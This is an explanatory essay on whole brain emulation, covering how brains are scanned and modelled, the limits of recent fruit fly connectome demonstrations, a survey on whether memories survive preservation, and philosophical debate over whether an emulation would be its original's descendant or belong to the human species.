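# Whole Brain Emulations as Descendants of Humanity

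## What a brain emulation is and how one would be made

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. To make one, researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to learn which nerve cells connect to each other and how each cell responds, build a model from the scan, and run it on a computer. If the process worked, the model would start out with the memories, habits and character of the person whose brain they scanned. Nobody has done this for a human being, and the attempts on worms and flies fall well short of the definition.

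"Upload" is a looser word for a brain emulation. It can mean the copy or the act of copying, and it suggests that a person travels from a body into a machine, which many philosophers deny. "Em" is the economist Robin Hanson's abbreviation for an emulation, from his scenario about an economy of such copies.

The idea reached a wide readership with *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a machine that scans a living brain layer by layer and transfers its functions to a computer. Hanson examined the economic consequences in the essay "If Uploads Come First" (1994) and the book *The Age of Em* (2016). *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, treated the idea as an engineering problem and set out what a scanner would have to capture and what computers would have to do with the data.

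Moravec thought of artificial minds as humanity's children. The comparison is hard to judge for emulations because an ordinary child inherits both DNA from two parents and, over the following years, a language, manners, beliefs and many habits. An emulation would have no genetic descent, which runs through reproduction and DNA, but it would inherit far more of the rest, even the original's memory of learning to swim. Its causal descent, which means having one's features because an earlier being had them, would therefore be unusually strong. How strong depends on how much of the original survives the copying, which is a question of neuroscience and engineering.

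### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its central distinction, between simulation and emulation, from the 2008 roadmap. A simulation matches the outputs of the system it models when given the same inputs and starting conditions, even if its internal workings differ. An emulation matches the outputs because it carries out the same internal causal steps. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory trace or report that it had none.

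By definition, an emulation's internal steps must match the brain's "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Every model leaves out some detail. A modeller might treat each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, divide it into compartments, or follow individual proteins, and nobody yet knows which level is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore grade models on how accurate the wiring is, what share of the neurons and which types of cell they contain, whether their connections change with experience, how detailed their neurons are, and how finely they divide time. They also consider neuromodulation, the process by which chemicals such as dopamine alter the behaviour of whole circuits. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons.

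A model that meets their minimum requirements counts as an emulation, even if it doesn't closely match the original brain. Researchers have to measure how close the match is separately, by comparing the model with recordings from the real brain. No model of any animal yet scores well on every dimension.

### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers first record neurons firing in a living animal as it senses and moves, because a wiring map does not show how strongly or quickly a cell responds. Methods that leave the skull closed, such as fMRI and EEG, cannot pick out single neurons, so researchers use invasive ones. Electrodes detect individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal, but only from hundreds or a few thousand cells. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow under a microscope, covers about a million neurons in mice, roughly 1% of the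 brain, but it typically takes one to thirty pictures a second and misses many spikes. Sessions last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head clamped in place. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, even in a worm with only 300.

In people, researchers can make such recordings only in clinical settings and from very small patches of tissue. A human emulation made with today's methods would therefore rest on almost no recordings of the original's own neurons, and modellers would have to fill the gap with data from other people or from animals.

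Technicians would map the brain's wiring after death, in a process called destructive scanning. They fix the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. The brain's activity is lost first. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, discuss aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, a technique known to preserve fine structure in laboratory animals. It keeps the wiring in place, and researchers expect it to keep the distribution of proteins, fats and nucleic acids too, but it stops all firing and lets the electrical and chemical gradients across cell membranes run down.

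Long-term memory seems able to survive such a halt. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) cites an operation in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops. The patients wake with their long-term memories and personality largely intact, as do some avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold. Short-term memory probably depends on passing states of the cells, so an emulation would likely wake without whatever the original had in mind just before the procedure. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* cites an experiment in which worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after being frozen and revived. One of that paper's authors ran the experiment, and no independent group has repeated it. In all these cases the original brain started working again, so the evidence shows that the information can outlast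 the activity, but not whether anyone could read it out of brain slices.

Electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells in brain slices well but reveals little of their chemistry, including which receptors are at a synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) and which ion channels a cell has. The receptors and channels determine how strongly the synapse acts and how readily the cell fires. Expansion microscopy may help. It swells the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve single synapses, and it keeps molecular labels in place. So far nobody has used it to map a whole brain of any size at that level of detail.

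Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Signals do not always follow this map. Randi and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Zanichelli and colleagues describe, stimulated neurons in the head of the worm *C. elegans* and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often flowed differently from what the anatomy predicted, because some of them travel outside the synapses.

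To run a connectome, modellers must add values for how excitable each cell is, how strong each synapse is and how long a signal takes to cross it. If they have recordings from the same animal, they can tune these values until the model reproduces the recordings, although many different settings may fit equally well unless the experimenters also stimulated particular cells and recorded the effects. Without recordings, they must infer function from structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. This is probably the stage at which an emulation is most likely to lose what distinguishes the individual, because modellers would naturally replace a missing personal value with the species average.

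Running the model is less of a worry than it used to be. Large clusters of graphics processors have already run networks approaching the size of a human brain, though with very simplified neurons. Computers can therefore handle the scale, but these runs reveal nothing about any particular person's brain. A mouse emulation needs about 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, while the largest single processor that Zanichelli and colleagues list has 288 gigabytes. The model must therefore be spread across many chips, and the traffic between them becomes the bottleneck. To keep the task manageable, modellers usually leave out neuromodulation and much of plasticity, the lasting change in connections that comes with experience. If long-term memory depends on such changes, a human emulation with frozen connections would remember the original's life but form no new long-term memories.

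Finally, the model needs a body, real or virtual, that turns its motor signals into movement and feeds sight, sound, touch and hormones back in. In a living animal, the spinal cord, muscles, glands and sense organs do this, but a brain scan doesn't include most of them. Engineers have to invent a replacement, and the fly models show how much can depend on their choices.

### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

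Complete connectomes exist only for very small animals. Researchers have about ten for *C. elegans*, and for the adult fruit fly they have proofread maps of a female brain and a male central nervous system. Several groups have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons, but they were still correcting the tracings as of September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed block is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

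The human record is also about one cubic millimetre, taken from the temporal cortex. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, of which people have fully proofread 104. Zanichelli and colleagues put the block at 0.00007% of the brain, which is correct for a human brain of around 1.4 million cubic millimetres. (A table in the same report gives 0.000001%, which is about 70 times too low.) At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than two thousand times the storage that a mouse brain would need.

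The cost per neuron of mapping a connectome has fallen steeply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, in 2025 dollars, the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per reconstructed neuron, while recent zebrafish work cost about $100. The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so a human connectome would cost about $8.6 trillion at the zebrafish price.

That figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Human neurons are much larger than those of a fish larva and branch more intricately, so each would need more imaging and correction, and the true cost at today's prices could be far higher. But prices may keep falling, and another drop as large as the one from worm to zebrafish would bring the total to about $52 billion, which a large government programme could afford. That money would buy only a wiring map, with no recordings, little chemistry and no working model.

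### The fruit fly as a test

Most of what we know about turning a connectome into behaviour comes from the fruit fly, *Drosophila*. Much of the recent work builds on a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They started from the connectome of a female brain, with over 127,400 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and represented every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Each unit adds up its inputs as a voltage that drains away over time, and fires when the voltage crosses a threshold.

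The strength of each connection in the model came almost directly from the map. It was the number of synapses from one neuron to the other multiplied by a constant, with a minus sign if the first neuron inhibits its targets. The constant was the same for the entire brain, and it was the only number Shiu and colleagues had to fit. They set it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second produced about 80% of the maximum firing in a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube.

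With that one adjustment, the model did surprisingly well. Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of its predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, against experiments on living flies, and 91% were correct. This was despite the model having no spontaneous firing, no electrical synapses, and no neuromodulation beyond plain excitation and inhibition. The wiring seems to determine much of how those circuits function.

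In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate, driven in part by Shiu's model. Human Progress reprinted the company's announcement, titled *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, and eventually a human brain.

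The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The program runs in a loop of 15-millisecond steps. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model, and the model updates its firing. The software then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from brain to body. A real fly has more than a thousand of them. These readings steer controllers that other researchers' software had already trained to walk like a fly, and the movement changes what the fly senses next. The team chose by hand how much each neuron's firing should alter movements, such as turning speed. Signals from the eyes entered the brain model but were "decorative", with little influence on what the fly did. Hunger, learning and hormonal change were largely missing.

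Other supporters of brain emulation were among the sharpest critics. In *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, Zeleznikow-Johnston asked whether the model showed the known neural signature of a fly's sense of direction, and how it could control a body without anything like a spinal cord. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation research, asked for careful definitions and agreed measures of success before anyone makes such claims again.

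*The digital sphinx* illustrates the difficulty with an experiment that joins a worm's connectome to a fly's simulated body through an interface with adjustable parameters, then trains the interface by trial and error until the fly walks. Because the fly can walk convincingly with the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, an observer can learn very little about the wiring from a convincing walk. A reviewer at the journal *eLife* read the paper chiefly as a reply to Eon's publicity.

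The criticism applies to some of Eon's behaviours more than others. By the definitions above, the walking is a simulation, because the controllers learned only to match the outward movement. The feeding response to sugar could more reasonably be called a crude, partial emulation, because it runs through a mapped circuit that Shiu and colleagues had checked against real flies.

On 3 September 2026, in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, Michał Januszewski and Viren Jain announced the publication of a better map, which covers the complete central nervous system of a male fly. They made it with partners at the HHMI Janelia research campus and described it as the largest brain map to date. It has about 166,000 neurons and includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. Within days, hobbyists were posting videos of the connectome playing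 the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*, and steering a robot.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these demonstrations. Most of those he could trace did not run a full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had been trained heavily on a single piece of music and made little use of what it "saw". Other projects put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, or used training to change the connectome's own connections, so the mapped wiring contributed little. Mineault writes that getting an intact connectome to sense and act by itself is still a research problem.

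Mineault also explains that the simplest model, Shiu's, captures little that is specific to an individual animal. Every neuron in it has the same resting voltage, threshold, time constant and delay, and every synapse has the same basic strength. In real brains all of these vary, and some of the variation comes from the animal's experience. The model's synapse counts come from one particular fly, but wiring is very similar from one fly to the next, so most of what the counts record is common to the species.

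The tests have the same bias, because all fruit flies feed and groom, and the living flies in the experiments were necessarily different animals from the one whose brain was imaged. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues similarly observe that Shiu's result concerns instinct, not an individual's long-term memory. A more searching test could, in principle, use the stable quirks found among genetically identical flies, which Zanichelli and colleagues compare to personalities. Some flies prefer to turn left and others right, and the preference lasts for days. If a model turned the way its own original did, it would have inherited something from that fly in particular.

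Such a test needs recordings and a wiring map, or connectome, from the same animal, and these pairs are very rare. The most promising candidate is a larval zebrafish. Researchers recorded over 70,000 of its neurons for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome to be ready in roughly a year.

The problem is more serious in mammals. Mineault notes that wiring drives function in flies, whereas learning accounts for much of it in the mammalian cortex. Giving every neuron identical settings may do little harm to a fly's feeding reflex, but in a human brain it could well erase most of what distinguished the original person from anyone else.

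### Whether wiring carries memory and character

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a connectome, the brain's wiring diagram, would be enough for a mind, let alone for a particular person. He starts with what it omits. Serotonin, dopamine, noradrenaline and many neuropeptides can change how a neuron behaves or switch a circuit on or off. In *C. elegans*, the simplest nervous system mapped in full, every neuron and synapse can be affected in this way. The connectome also omits steroid hormones, though testosterone and cortisol help predict aggression. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, presumably without rewiring anything.

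Mandelbaum then argues that an upload built from the connectome would lack the character traits people see in themselves, such as being energetic, patient or calm. He imagines a sluggish, sickly copy of someone who was full of energy. A defender of emulation could say that these traits depend on chemistry below the level of the neuron, and that a good emulation would include it. Mandelbaum replies that this gives up the idea's main attraction, that one could copy a brain without gathering every detail or understanding how it all works. If the copy has to be exact molecule by molecule, he thinks the project is out of reach for the foreseeable future.

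His argument is strong against anyone who treats the connectome as sufficient, but Zanichelli and colleagues do not. They grade models partly on neuromodulation and regard maps without molecular detail as inadequate. His argument gives weaker support to the claim that a scan must miss a person's character. Drugs show that mood can change while the wiring stays the same, but a temperament that lasts for forty years must have a cause that lasts as long. The likely candidates, such as the number of receptors on a cell or the size of a group of dopamine neurons, are physical features that a preserved brain might retain. A scan could also record much more than the wiring without copying every molecule. Mandelbaum does establish that the cheap version of the project, priced above at $100 a neuron, would leave out things that matter to who a person is.

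Neuroscientists disagree about where memory is. Memory researchers on a panel recount in The Transmitter that they first had to settle what "storage" meant. Molecular neuroscientists thought of a set of strengthened synapses, while systems neuroscientists thought of computations across a circuit. The systems neuroscientists also had in mind the finding that the activity representing a given thing can drift over time.

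Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tried to measure the disagreement. Between August and October 2024 they sent a paid questionnaire to researchers who had published on engrams (physical traces of memories) and to people listed in the programmes of a large conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They received 312 responses, 33 from the engram researchers (a 12.1% response rate) and 279 from the conference group (7.3%). About a quarter of those who began did not finish.

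Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, as opposed to molecular details. This seems to favor emulation, though today's connectomes record synaptic strength poorly. Respondents were more divided on whether one could in theory read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, biomolecules included, with 45.6% agreeing and 32.1% disagreeing. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how fine the snapshot would have to be, a majority thought it would need to capture the types and positions of at least some individual biomolecules. On that point, many neuroscientists are closer to Mandelbaum than one would expect from the 70.5% figure.

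Respondents also estimated the probability that an ideally preserved brain would hold enough information to decode some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41%, but answers clustered around 75% and 10%, with fewer in between. The engram researchers gave lower estimates than the conference group (30% against 50%), but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

There are reasons for some caution about these numbers. More than nine in ten of the people invited did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject, although the invitation mentioned only memory. Some respondents called their own answers "wild speculation". The questions assumed perfect preservation, which is seldom possible in real deaths. The researchers are also not neutral. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written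 a book that argues for abolishing death. Even so, theirs is the only formal survey of the question, and its results do not look slanted toward their views.

The median respondent expected an emulation of *C. elegans* around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125, with a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. Sandberg was more optimistic in 2014, when he estimated a 50% chance of a human emulation by 2064. Eon plans to emulate a mouse almost four decades before the survey's median date. The respondents gave their dates before the latest fly models appeared, and forecasts a century ahead are imprecise.

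Respondents to the survey gave a median 40% chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour if modellers had only the preserved brain and general data about the species. The median rose to 62% if modellers also had detailed recordings from the same animal's brain cells. For a human, those recordings would have to be made while the person was alive, and no current method can make them for more than a tiny part of the brain.

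## Whether copying a brain counts as having descendants

If an emulation woke with most of its original's memories and habits, "descendant" would be a natural word for it. People seldom need to say which sense of the word they mean, because ordinary children usually qualify in every sense. A daughter inherits DNA from her mother, learned partly from her how to speak and behave, and often looks like her.

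An emulation descends causally from its original, but not genetically. Resemblance is a third relation, which means only that two beings have similar features, whatever the cause. An adopted son who picks up his father's accent descends from him causally in that respect, but not genetically. A daughter who takes after nobody in the family has genetic descent with little resemblance, and unrelated strangers who look alike have only resemblance.

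We also cannot identify the parent by resemblance, because an original and its emulation resemble each other equally. To do that, we have to know which one was copied from the other.

Definitions of inheritance often mix these relations. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a trait as hereditary if offspring are more likely to resemble their parents in it than they otherwise would be, or if inheritance processes cause the similarity. By the first, looser criterion, children inherit their native language. Mameli (2005), in *The inheritance of features*, separates which features offspring inherit from which DNA they receive. He regards the standard DNA account as a version of a much older theory, in which parents pass on some special material at conception. An emulation would inherit many features without receiving any such material.

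### What passes from one generation to the next

The full double set of human chromosomes contains about 6 billion bases, the chemical "letters" of DNA, according to Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). A child gets half of them, about 3 billion, from each parent. A grandchild gets a quarter from each grandparent on average, or 1.5 billion, though the exact share varies because chromosomes are shuffled when eggs and sperm form. The expected share halves with each generation, so it is (1/2)^*n* after *n* generations and 1/1024, or about 5.9 million bases, after ten. The actual number could be much higher or could be zero, because DNA is passed down in long blocks, and each block either reaches a given descendant or doesn't.

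These shares count only the DNA inherited from the ancestor, not all the DNA that matches the ancestor's. Any two people's genomes match at well over 99% of positions, so a descendant ten generations on resembles the ancestor genetically almost as closely as a child does, even though more than 99.9% of the descendant's DNA came from other people.

The ancestor's DNA is divided among many descendants, but it is not necessarily lost. If everyone in the line has two children and no cousins marry, the tenth generation will have 1,024 descendants. Each carries 1/1024 of the ancestor's genome on average, which adds up to one whole genome.

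An emulation carries no DNA, but it inherits all the brain structure that the scan captured, from one parent instead of two. That inheritance does not halve with each generation. Even the tenth copy in a chain would hold as much of the scan as the first emulation did, apart from whatever each one learned or forgot before it was copied.

Genes helped build some of that structure. Suppose a gene variant gave the original an unusual number of dopamine receptors, and this made her restless. A detailed enough scan would record the receptors, so the emulation would be restless too, even though it didn't have the gene. It would also have her French and her memories of school, which no child receives at conception. But it would lack the effects her genes had outside the brain, as well as the variants she carried that had no visible effect on her but might have affected a grandchild.

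Her parents would also have influenced the emulation. Half of the genome that helped build her brain came from her father, but his contribution to the emulation can't be expressed as a fraction, because both parents' genes and everything that happened to her afterwards jointly shaped her brain's structure.

### What reproduction requires

Whether such an inheritance amounts to reproduction depends on what reproduction is, which philosophers of biology disagree about. Godfrey-Smith starts from a view close to common sense, in which reproduction produces a new individual, one or more particular earlier individuals are its main cause, and it is of the same kind as they are, "broadly understood". These conditions distinguish reproduction from growth, from the appearance of things with no definite parents, and from the making of waste and artefacts.

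An emulation may not meet the conditions for reproduction. If technicians destroy a brain to scan it and then run a single copy, the number of minds stays the same, which looks more like replacement than reproduction. Running two copies would remove that worry, even though the original would be gone. A bacterium that splits also stops existing as a single cell, and biologists still count it as having reproduced. The original person is arguably the main cause of the emulation, because its structure follows that of her brain, although engineers did the work.

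The emulation is also an artefact, running on hardware very different from a human body. That difference may matter less than it seems to, because offspring can look quite unlike their parents. Many ferns, for example, alternate between a leafy plant and a small, flat, heart-shaped one, each of which produces the other. But the fern's cycle returns to the leafy plant, whereas an emulation would produce only more emulations.

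James Griesemer set a stricter standard in 2000. Godfrey-Smith quotes his definition of reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is the piece of living matter that starts a new organism, such as a seed or a fertilised egg. Griesemer requires offspring to be "made from parts of the parents" and to develop until they can reproduce, but they need not look much like their parents.

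By this standard, making an emulation is not reproduction. The microscope takes pictures of the brain, and no part of the brain goes into the computer. Keeping a slice of the brain inside the computer's case would not make this reproduction, because nothing would grow from the slice. An emulation also starts as an adult rather than developing from a simpler beginning, and someone could copy it within a minute of first running it.

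Godfrey-Smith agrees that many kinds of reproduction involve material overlap, but he denies that it is essential. His main evidence is retroviruses, the group that includes HIV. A retrovirus infects a cell and causes it to copy the viral RNA sequence into its own DNA. Later the cell transcribes the viral genes back into RNA and makes the proteins for new virus particles. The new particles get their sequence from the old one but contain none of its matter, unless some happens to be recycled. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, in which the parent supplies the form of the offspring but not the matter. Retroviruses vary, pass on their variations and evolve. Godfrey-Smith wants a concept of reproduction that can explain evolution, so he thinks a definition that leaves them out is too narrow.

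Prions are a more doubtful example. A prion is a misfolded protein that causes other proteins of the same type to misfold in the same way, as in mad cow disease. The "parent" changes only the shape of the "offspring", which already existed with its full amino acid sequence. Godfrey-Smith calls this "very dubious as a case of reproduction", because it may be better described as one thing altering another.

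An emulation could resemble either a retrovirus or a prion, depending on how engineers build it. If nearly all of the model's organisation comes from the scan, the original is related to the emulation roughly as an old virus particle is to a new one, with the computer in the place of the infected cell. If modellers fill many gaps with species averages, much less of the emulation's organisation comes from the original. Adjusting a generic human brain model to fit one person's wiring would be much more like what a prion does.

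Godfrey-Smith's reason for including retroviruses also applies better to copying emulations than to making the first one from a living brain. If people copied emulations repeatedly, each copy would pass on what it had learned, and some would probably be copied more often than others. That population could evolve, which is a good reason to say that emulations reproduce. The step from a living brain to an emulation happens only once, at the start of the line. Godfrey-Smith's examples of formal reproduction also all come from below the level of the cell, so applying the idea to whole people extends his account.

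### A child made from a computer file

However, Godfrey-Smith did accept a case involving people. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on his book, Daniel Dennett imagined a couple, Herb and Alice, who have their genomes sequenced. A program imitates meiosis, the shuffling that produces eggs and sperm, and combines the results into a new genome. A laboratory synthesizes the DNA and puts it into the nucleus of a human egg, which grows into a boy named Hal. No molecule has passed from Herb or Alice to Hal, but Dennett thinks Hal is clearly their biological offspring. Godfrey-Smith agrees in his reply, and adds that the woman who provided the egg is a parent too.

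Dennett and Godfrey-Smith disagree about why. Dennett holds that genes are information, that reproduction transmits it, and that the medium is irrelevant. Godfrey-Smith thinks genes are physical strands of DNA and that what matters is "the re-creation of structure in a new generation". He says a computer can help with that without making inheritance a matter of information. He points out that a computer could just as well blend Herb's and Alice's facial features and build a robot with the resulting face, though he does not call the robot their child.

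The emulation, like Hal, is a structure that someone has read into a file and built again, so both explanations seem at first to favour it. But the structure that went from Herb and Alice to Hal was their genomes, and Hal is a human being with human cells. Someone could accept Hal and reject the emulation by insisting that biological offspring must have their parents' genes in some form. Dennett's argument shows that parents can pass on their genes without passing on the DNA itself, but it doesn't show that a brain scan can replace those genes.

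A later remark by Godfrey-Smith fits emulations better. When Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a laboratory-made genome in 2010, Godfrey-Smith wrote to Dennett that it had "a formal parent and a material parent". The original would be an emulation's formal parent, but the emulation's material would come from a chip factory.

### Whether an emulation could belong to *Homo sapiens*

Being descended from a human is different from belonging to the human species. Many people think of a species as a class of similar things, as gold is the class of atoms with 79 protons. On that view, an emulation similar enough to us might belong to our species. In *A Matter of Individuality*, Hull (1978) argued that biologists should abandon this view. He claimed that a species must be a historical entity, located in a particular stretch of space and time, to play its part in evolution. Prieto, in *Individuality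 and selection redux*, quotes him making the same claim about genes and organisms. On this account, each is a particular thing with a beginning and an end, and a species is a larger such thing, a lineage.

The essay *What is an individual* contrasts species with chemical elements. An atom with gold's atomic number is gold wherever it comes from, but humanoids on another planet who were biologically identical to us would not be *Homo sapiens*, because they would not belong to the lineage that arose on Earth. Hull's view has largely prevailed. Devitt (2018), who thinks that intrinsic features also matter, writes in *Historical Biological Essentialism* that the consensus is that an organism's species is determined by its history and not by anything internal to it.

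An emulation has a better claim than the humanoids because it comes from a member of our species. But that is enough only if a brain scan counts as a link in the lineage. If reproduction requires Griesemer's material overlap, a scan doesn't count, and an emulation is a product of *Homo sapiens* in the way that a portrait is. If formal reproduction is enough, an emulation may descend from *Homo sapiens*, but it could still belong to a new species. Birds descend from dinosaurs with teeth and long bony tails, yet a sparrow is not the same species as its Jurassic ancestors. A population of emulations that exchanged no genes with biological humans would look like a separate branch from the start.

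Emulations might not form a single lineage. Dupré argues in *What Species Are Individuals?* that a lineage needs some coherence to count as an individual, and that sexual reproduction is the most plausible source of it. Most species do not reproduce sexually, however, and he suggests that each organism in those species might be said to start a new lineage. Since emulations would multiply by copying, his reasoning suggests that every scanned person could found a separate lineage, with nothing connecting one person's copies to another's.

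Biologists also often define a species as a set of populations whose members can mate and have fertile offspring with one another but not with outsiders. An emulation cannot have offspring by mating, but that alone does not exclude it, since a two-year-old and an infertile man of ninety cannot either, and both are human. They belong to the species because they were born into an interbreeding population and got their DNA from it. An emulation has no such connection, so it fits this definition less well than it fits Hull's.

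Even if an emulation did not belong to the human species, it could still be called human in another sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* notes that the adjective has several meanings, and membership of the lineage that split from other hominins is only one of them. Whether humanity could consist of emulations alone is therefore a separate question from whether emulations belong to the species.

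### Four difficult cases

Most real descendants combine several of these relations, so unusual cases are useful for finding out which of them matters.

Suppose a programmer writes random numbers into a computer and, by chance, they match a living woman's brain in every detail. The program would say that it remembered her childhood. It would resemble her completely but would not descend from her, either genetically or causally, because she had no influence on what it contains. Dennett considers a similar case, an infant who by cosmic coincidence is genetically identical to Hal, and denies that the infant is Herb and Alice's offspring. This seems right, and it means that resemblance is not enough for descent. But only records of how the program came to exist, and not the program itself, could show whether it was copied from her or matched her by chance.

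Dennett dismisses coincidences on this scale as impossible "in every sense that matters", but partial matches without descent are common. The fruit fly model fits many flies that no one scanned. Similarly, a generic human brain model might resemble a particular cautious, sociable person quite well without being derived from her, so only distinctive behaviour would be good evidence of causal descent.

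A model averaged from the brains of 1,000 people would have causal descent from all of them, though it is not strictly an emulation by the definition used here, because it does not model one particular brain. If the donors contributed equally, each would account for about a thousandth of the model, close to the 1/1024 of a genome that a person contributes to a descendant ten generations later. But averaging tends to cancel out whatever is peculiar to each donor, whereas a block of DNA can survive ten generations intact. If half the donors had a strong preference for turning left and the other half for turning right, the model would have no preference.

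The 1,000 donors are joint causal ancestors of the model, but calling each of them a parent seems a stretch. Godfrey-Smith's conditions allow more than one parent and set no maximum, and Dennett suggests treating the number of parents as variable, as when a child learns a word from hearing several people say it. The case therefore supports treating causal descent as a matter of degree. If the circuits worked together, an engineer could keep more of each donor by taking different circuits from different people instead of averaging them all, which would be closer to meiosis.

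Editing raises the opposite problem. Suppose editors repeatedly revise an emulation of a shy violinist until it is a bold chess player who remembers nothing of the violinist's life. It no longer resembles her, but if causal descent is what matters, it may still be her descendant, just as a son who is nothing like his mother is still her son. That answer is persuasive if her brain still explains something about the result, such as how its visual system works. If the editors have overwritten everything, her features no longer explain any of its features, and its only connection to her is that it started from her scan.

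If each revision preserved 90% of the remaining inherited structure, about 35% would be left after ten revisions, and it would take about 66 revisions to bring the share below 1/1024. A heavily edited emulation could easily keep more of its original's brain structure than a distant descendant keeps of an ancestor's genome, though the two percentages measure different kinds of inheritance.

Finally, an emulation might store its original's genome as a file. At two bits per base, the genome's 6 billion bases would fill about 1.5 gigabytes. If genes are information, as Dennett holds, the emulation would have all of the original's genes, whereas on Godfrey-Smith's view it would have a description of them. On either view, deleting the file would not change how the emulation thinks or behaves.

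The genome on file would also leave out the genetic variation among the body's cells. Using typical mutation rates, Godfrey-Smith calculates that two cells in one person's body would differ at about 144 points in their DNA if each were 40 rounds of division from their common ancestor. The file would contain the genome of one cell, or a composite.

Having someone's genome is different from descending from them. An identical twin has nearly the same genome as her sister but is not her child. Piotrowska (2018), in *Is 'Assisted Reproduction' Reproduction?*, reports wide agreement among bioethicists that shared genes are not enough to make one being the offspring of another. The twin case supports defining genetic descent by a chain of reproduction rather than by having a particular sequence.

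The file could become part of such a chain if a laboratory turned it back into DNA and put that DNA into an egg. This would produce a clone of the original person, or a child like Hal if the DNA were combined with a second person's genome. The original person would be the genetic parent in either case, and the emulation would only have stored the data, much as Dennett allows that Herb and Alice's sequences might pass through a satellite on their way to Hal.

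### Hanson's comparison with having children

In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Robin Hanson (2016) asks how anyone alive today could influence the distant future. He thinks it is hard, and compares it to standing in a river and trying to affect someone far downstream, since most disturbances fade along the way. For example, if someone opens an extra sandwich shop, another may soon close, leaving the city with as many as before.

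He writes that for billions of years, living things have most commonly influenced the distant future by having more offspring that survive to reproduce. He infers from how common this method is that it works better than most. He thinks it works because a complex world keeps adjusting to whatever is already in it, so the more someone fills the world with things like herself, the more room there will be for such things later.

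Hanson argues that because each em comes from a scan of a particular person, that person can expect a great deal of influence over it, and their parents and grandparents can expect a related influence. He calls this "quite similar" to the usual strategy in the biosphere of promoting future creatures that share many of one's details.

One weakness of the comparison is that its evidence comes from billions of years of success by organisms that passed on genes, along with bodies that could feed and repair themselves. Ems would pass on memories, skills and temperament, and would depend on computers, electricity and someone's willingness to run them. Hanson's explanation could still hold for ems, since employers and institutions might well adapt to whichever minds were most common, but the record of biological reproduction cannot show that it would.

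A further objection is that likeness and influence are not enough to make someone a parent. Influence alone does not produce descendants, since Hanson's list of ways to shape the future includes saving money, making innovations and taking control of a long-lived institution, and nobody calls the results descendants. Nor does likeness alone, as the randomly generated brain shows. Even the two together may not be enough, since a teacher could train a student to think, argue and even gesture like the teacher, and the student would still not be the teacher's child.

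Hanson can fairly answer that he compared two strategies for influencing the future and did not claim that an original is an em's parent. A difference between the student and an em also supports his case. The teacher altered an existing person, as a prion alters a protein, but no such person exists before an em runs. If the scan supplies nearly all of the em's organisation, this particular mind exists because of the original, which is part of what we expect of a parent.

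Other parts of parenthood are missing. Children need someone to raise them, usually their parents, but an em would wake as an adult who needed no raising. After a destructive scan, the original would not be there to take responsibility for the em. The word "parent" covers adoptive parents, who have that responsibility without genetic descent, and anonymous sperm donors, who have genetic descent without the responsibility, but an original who died in the scan would have neither.

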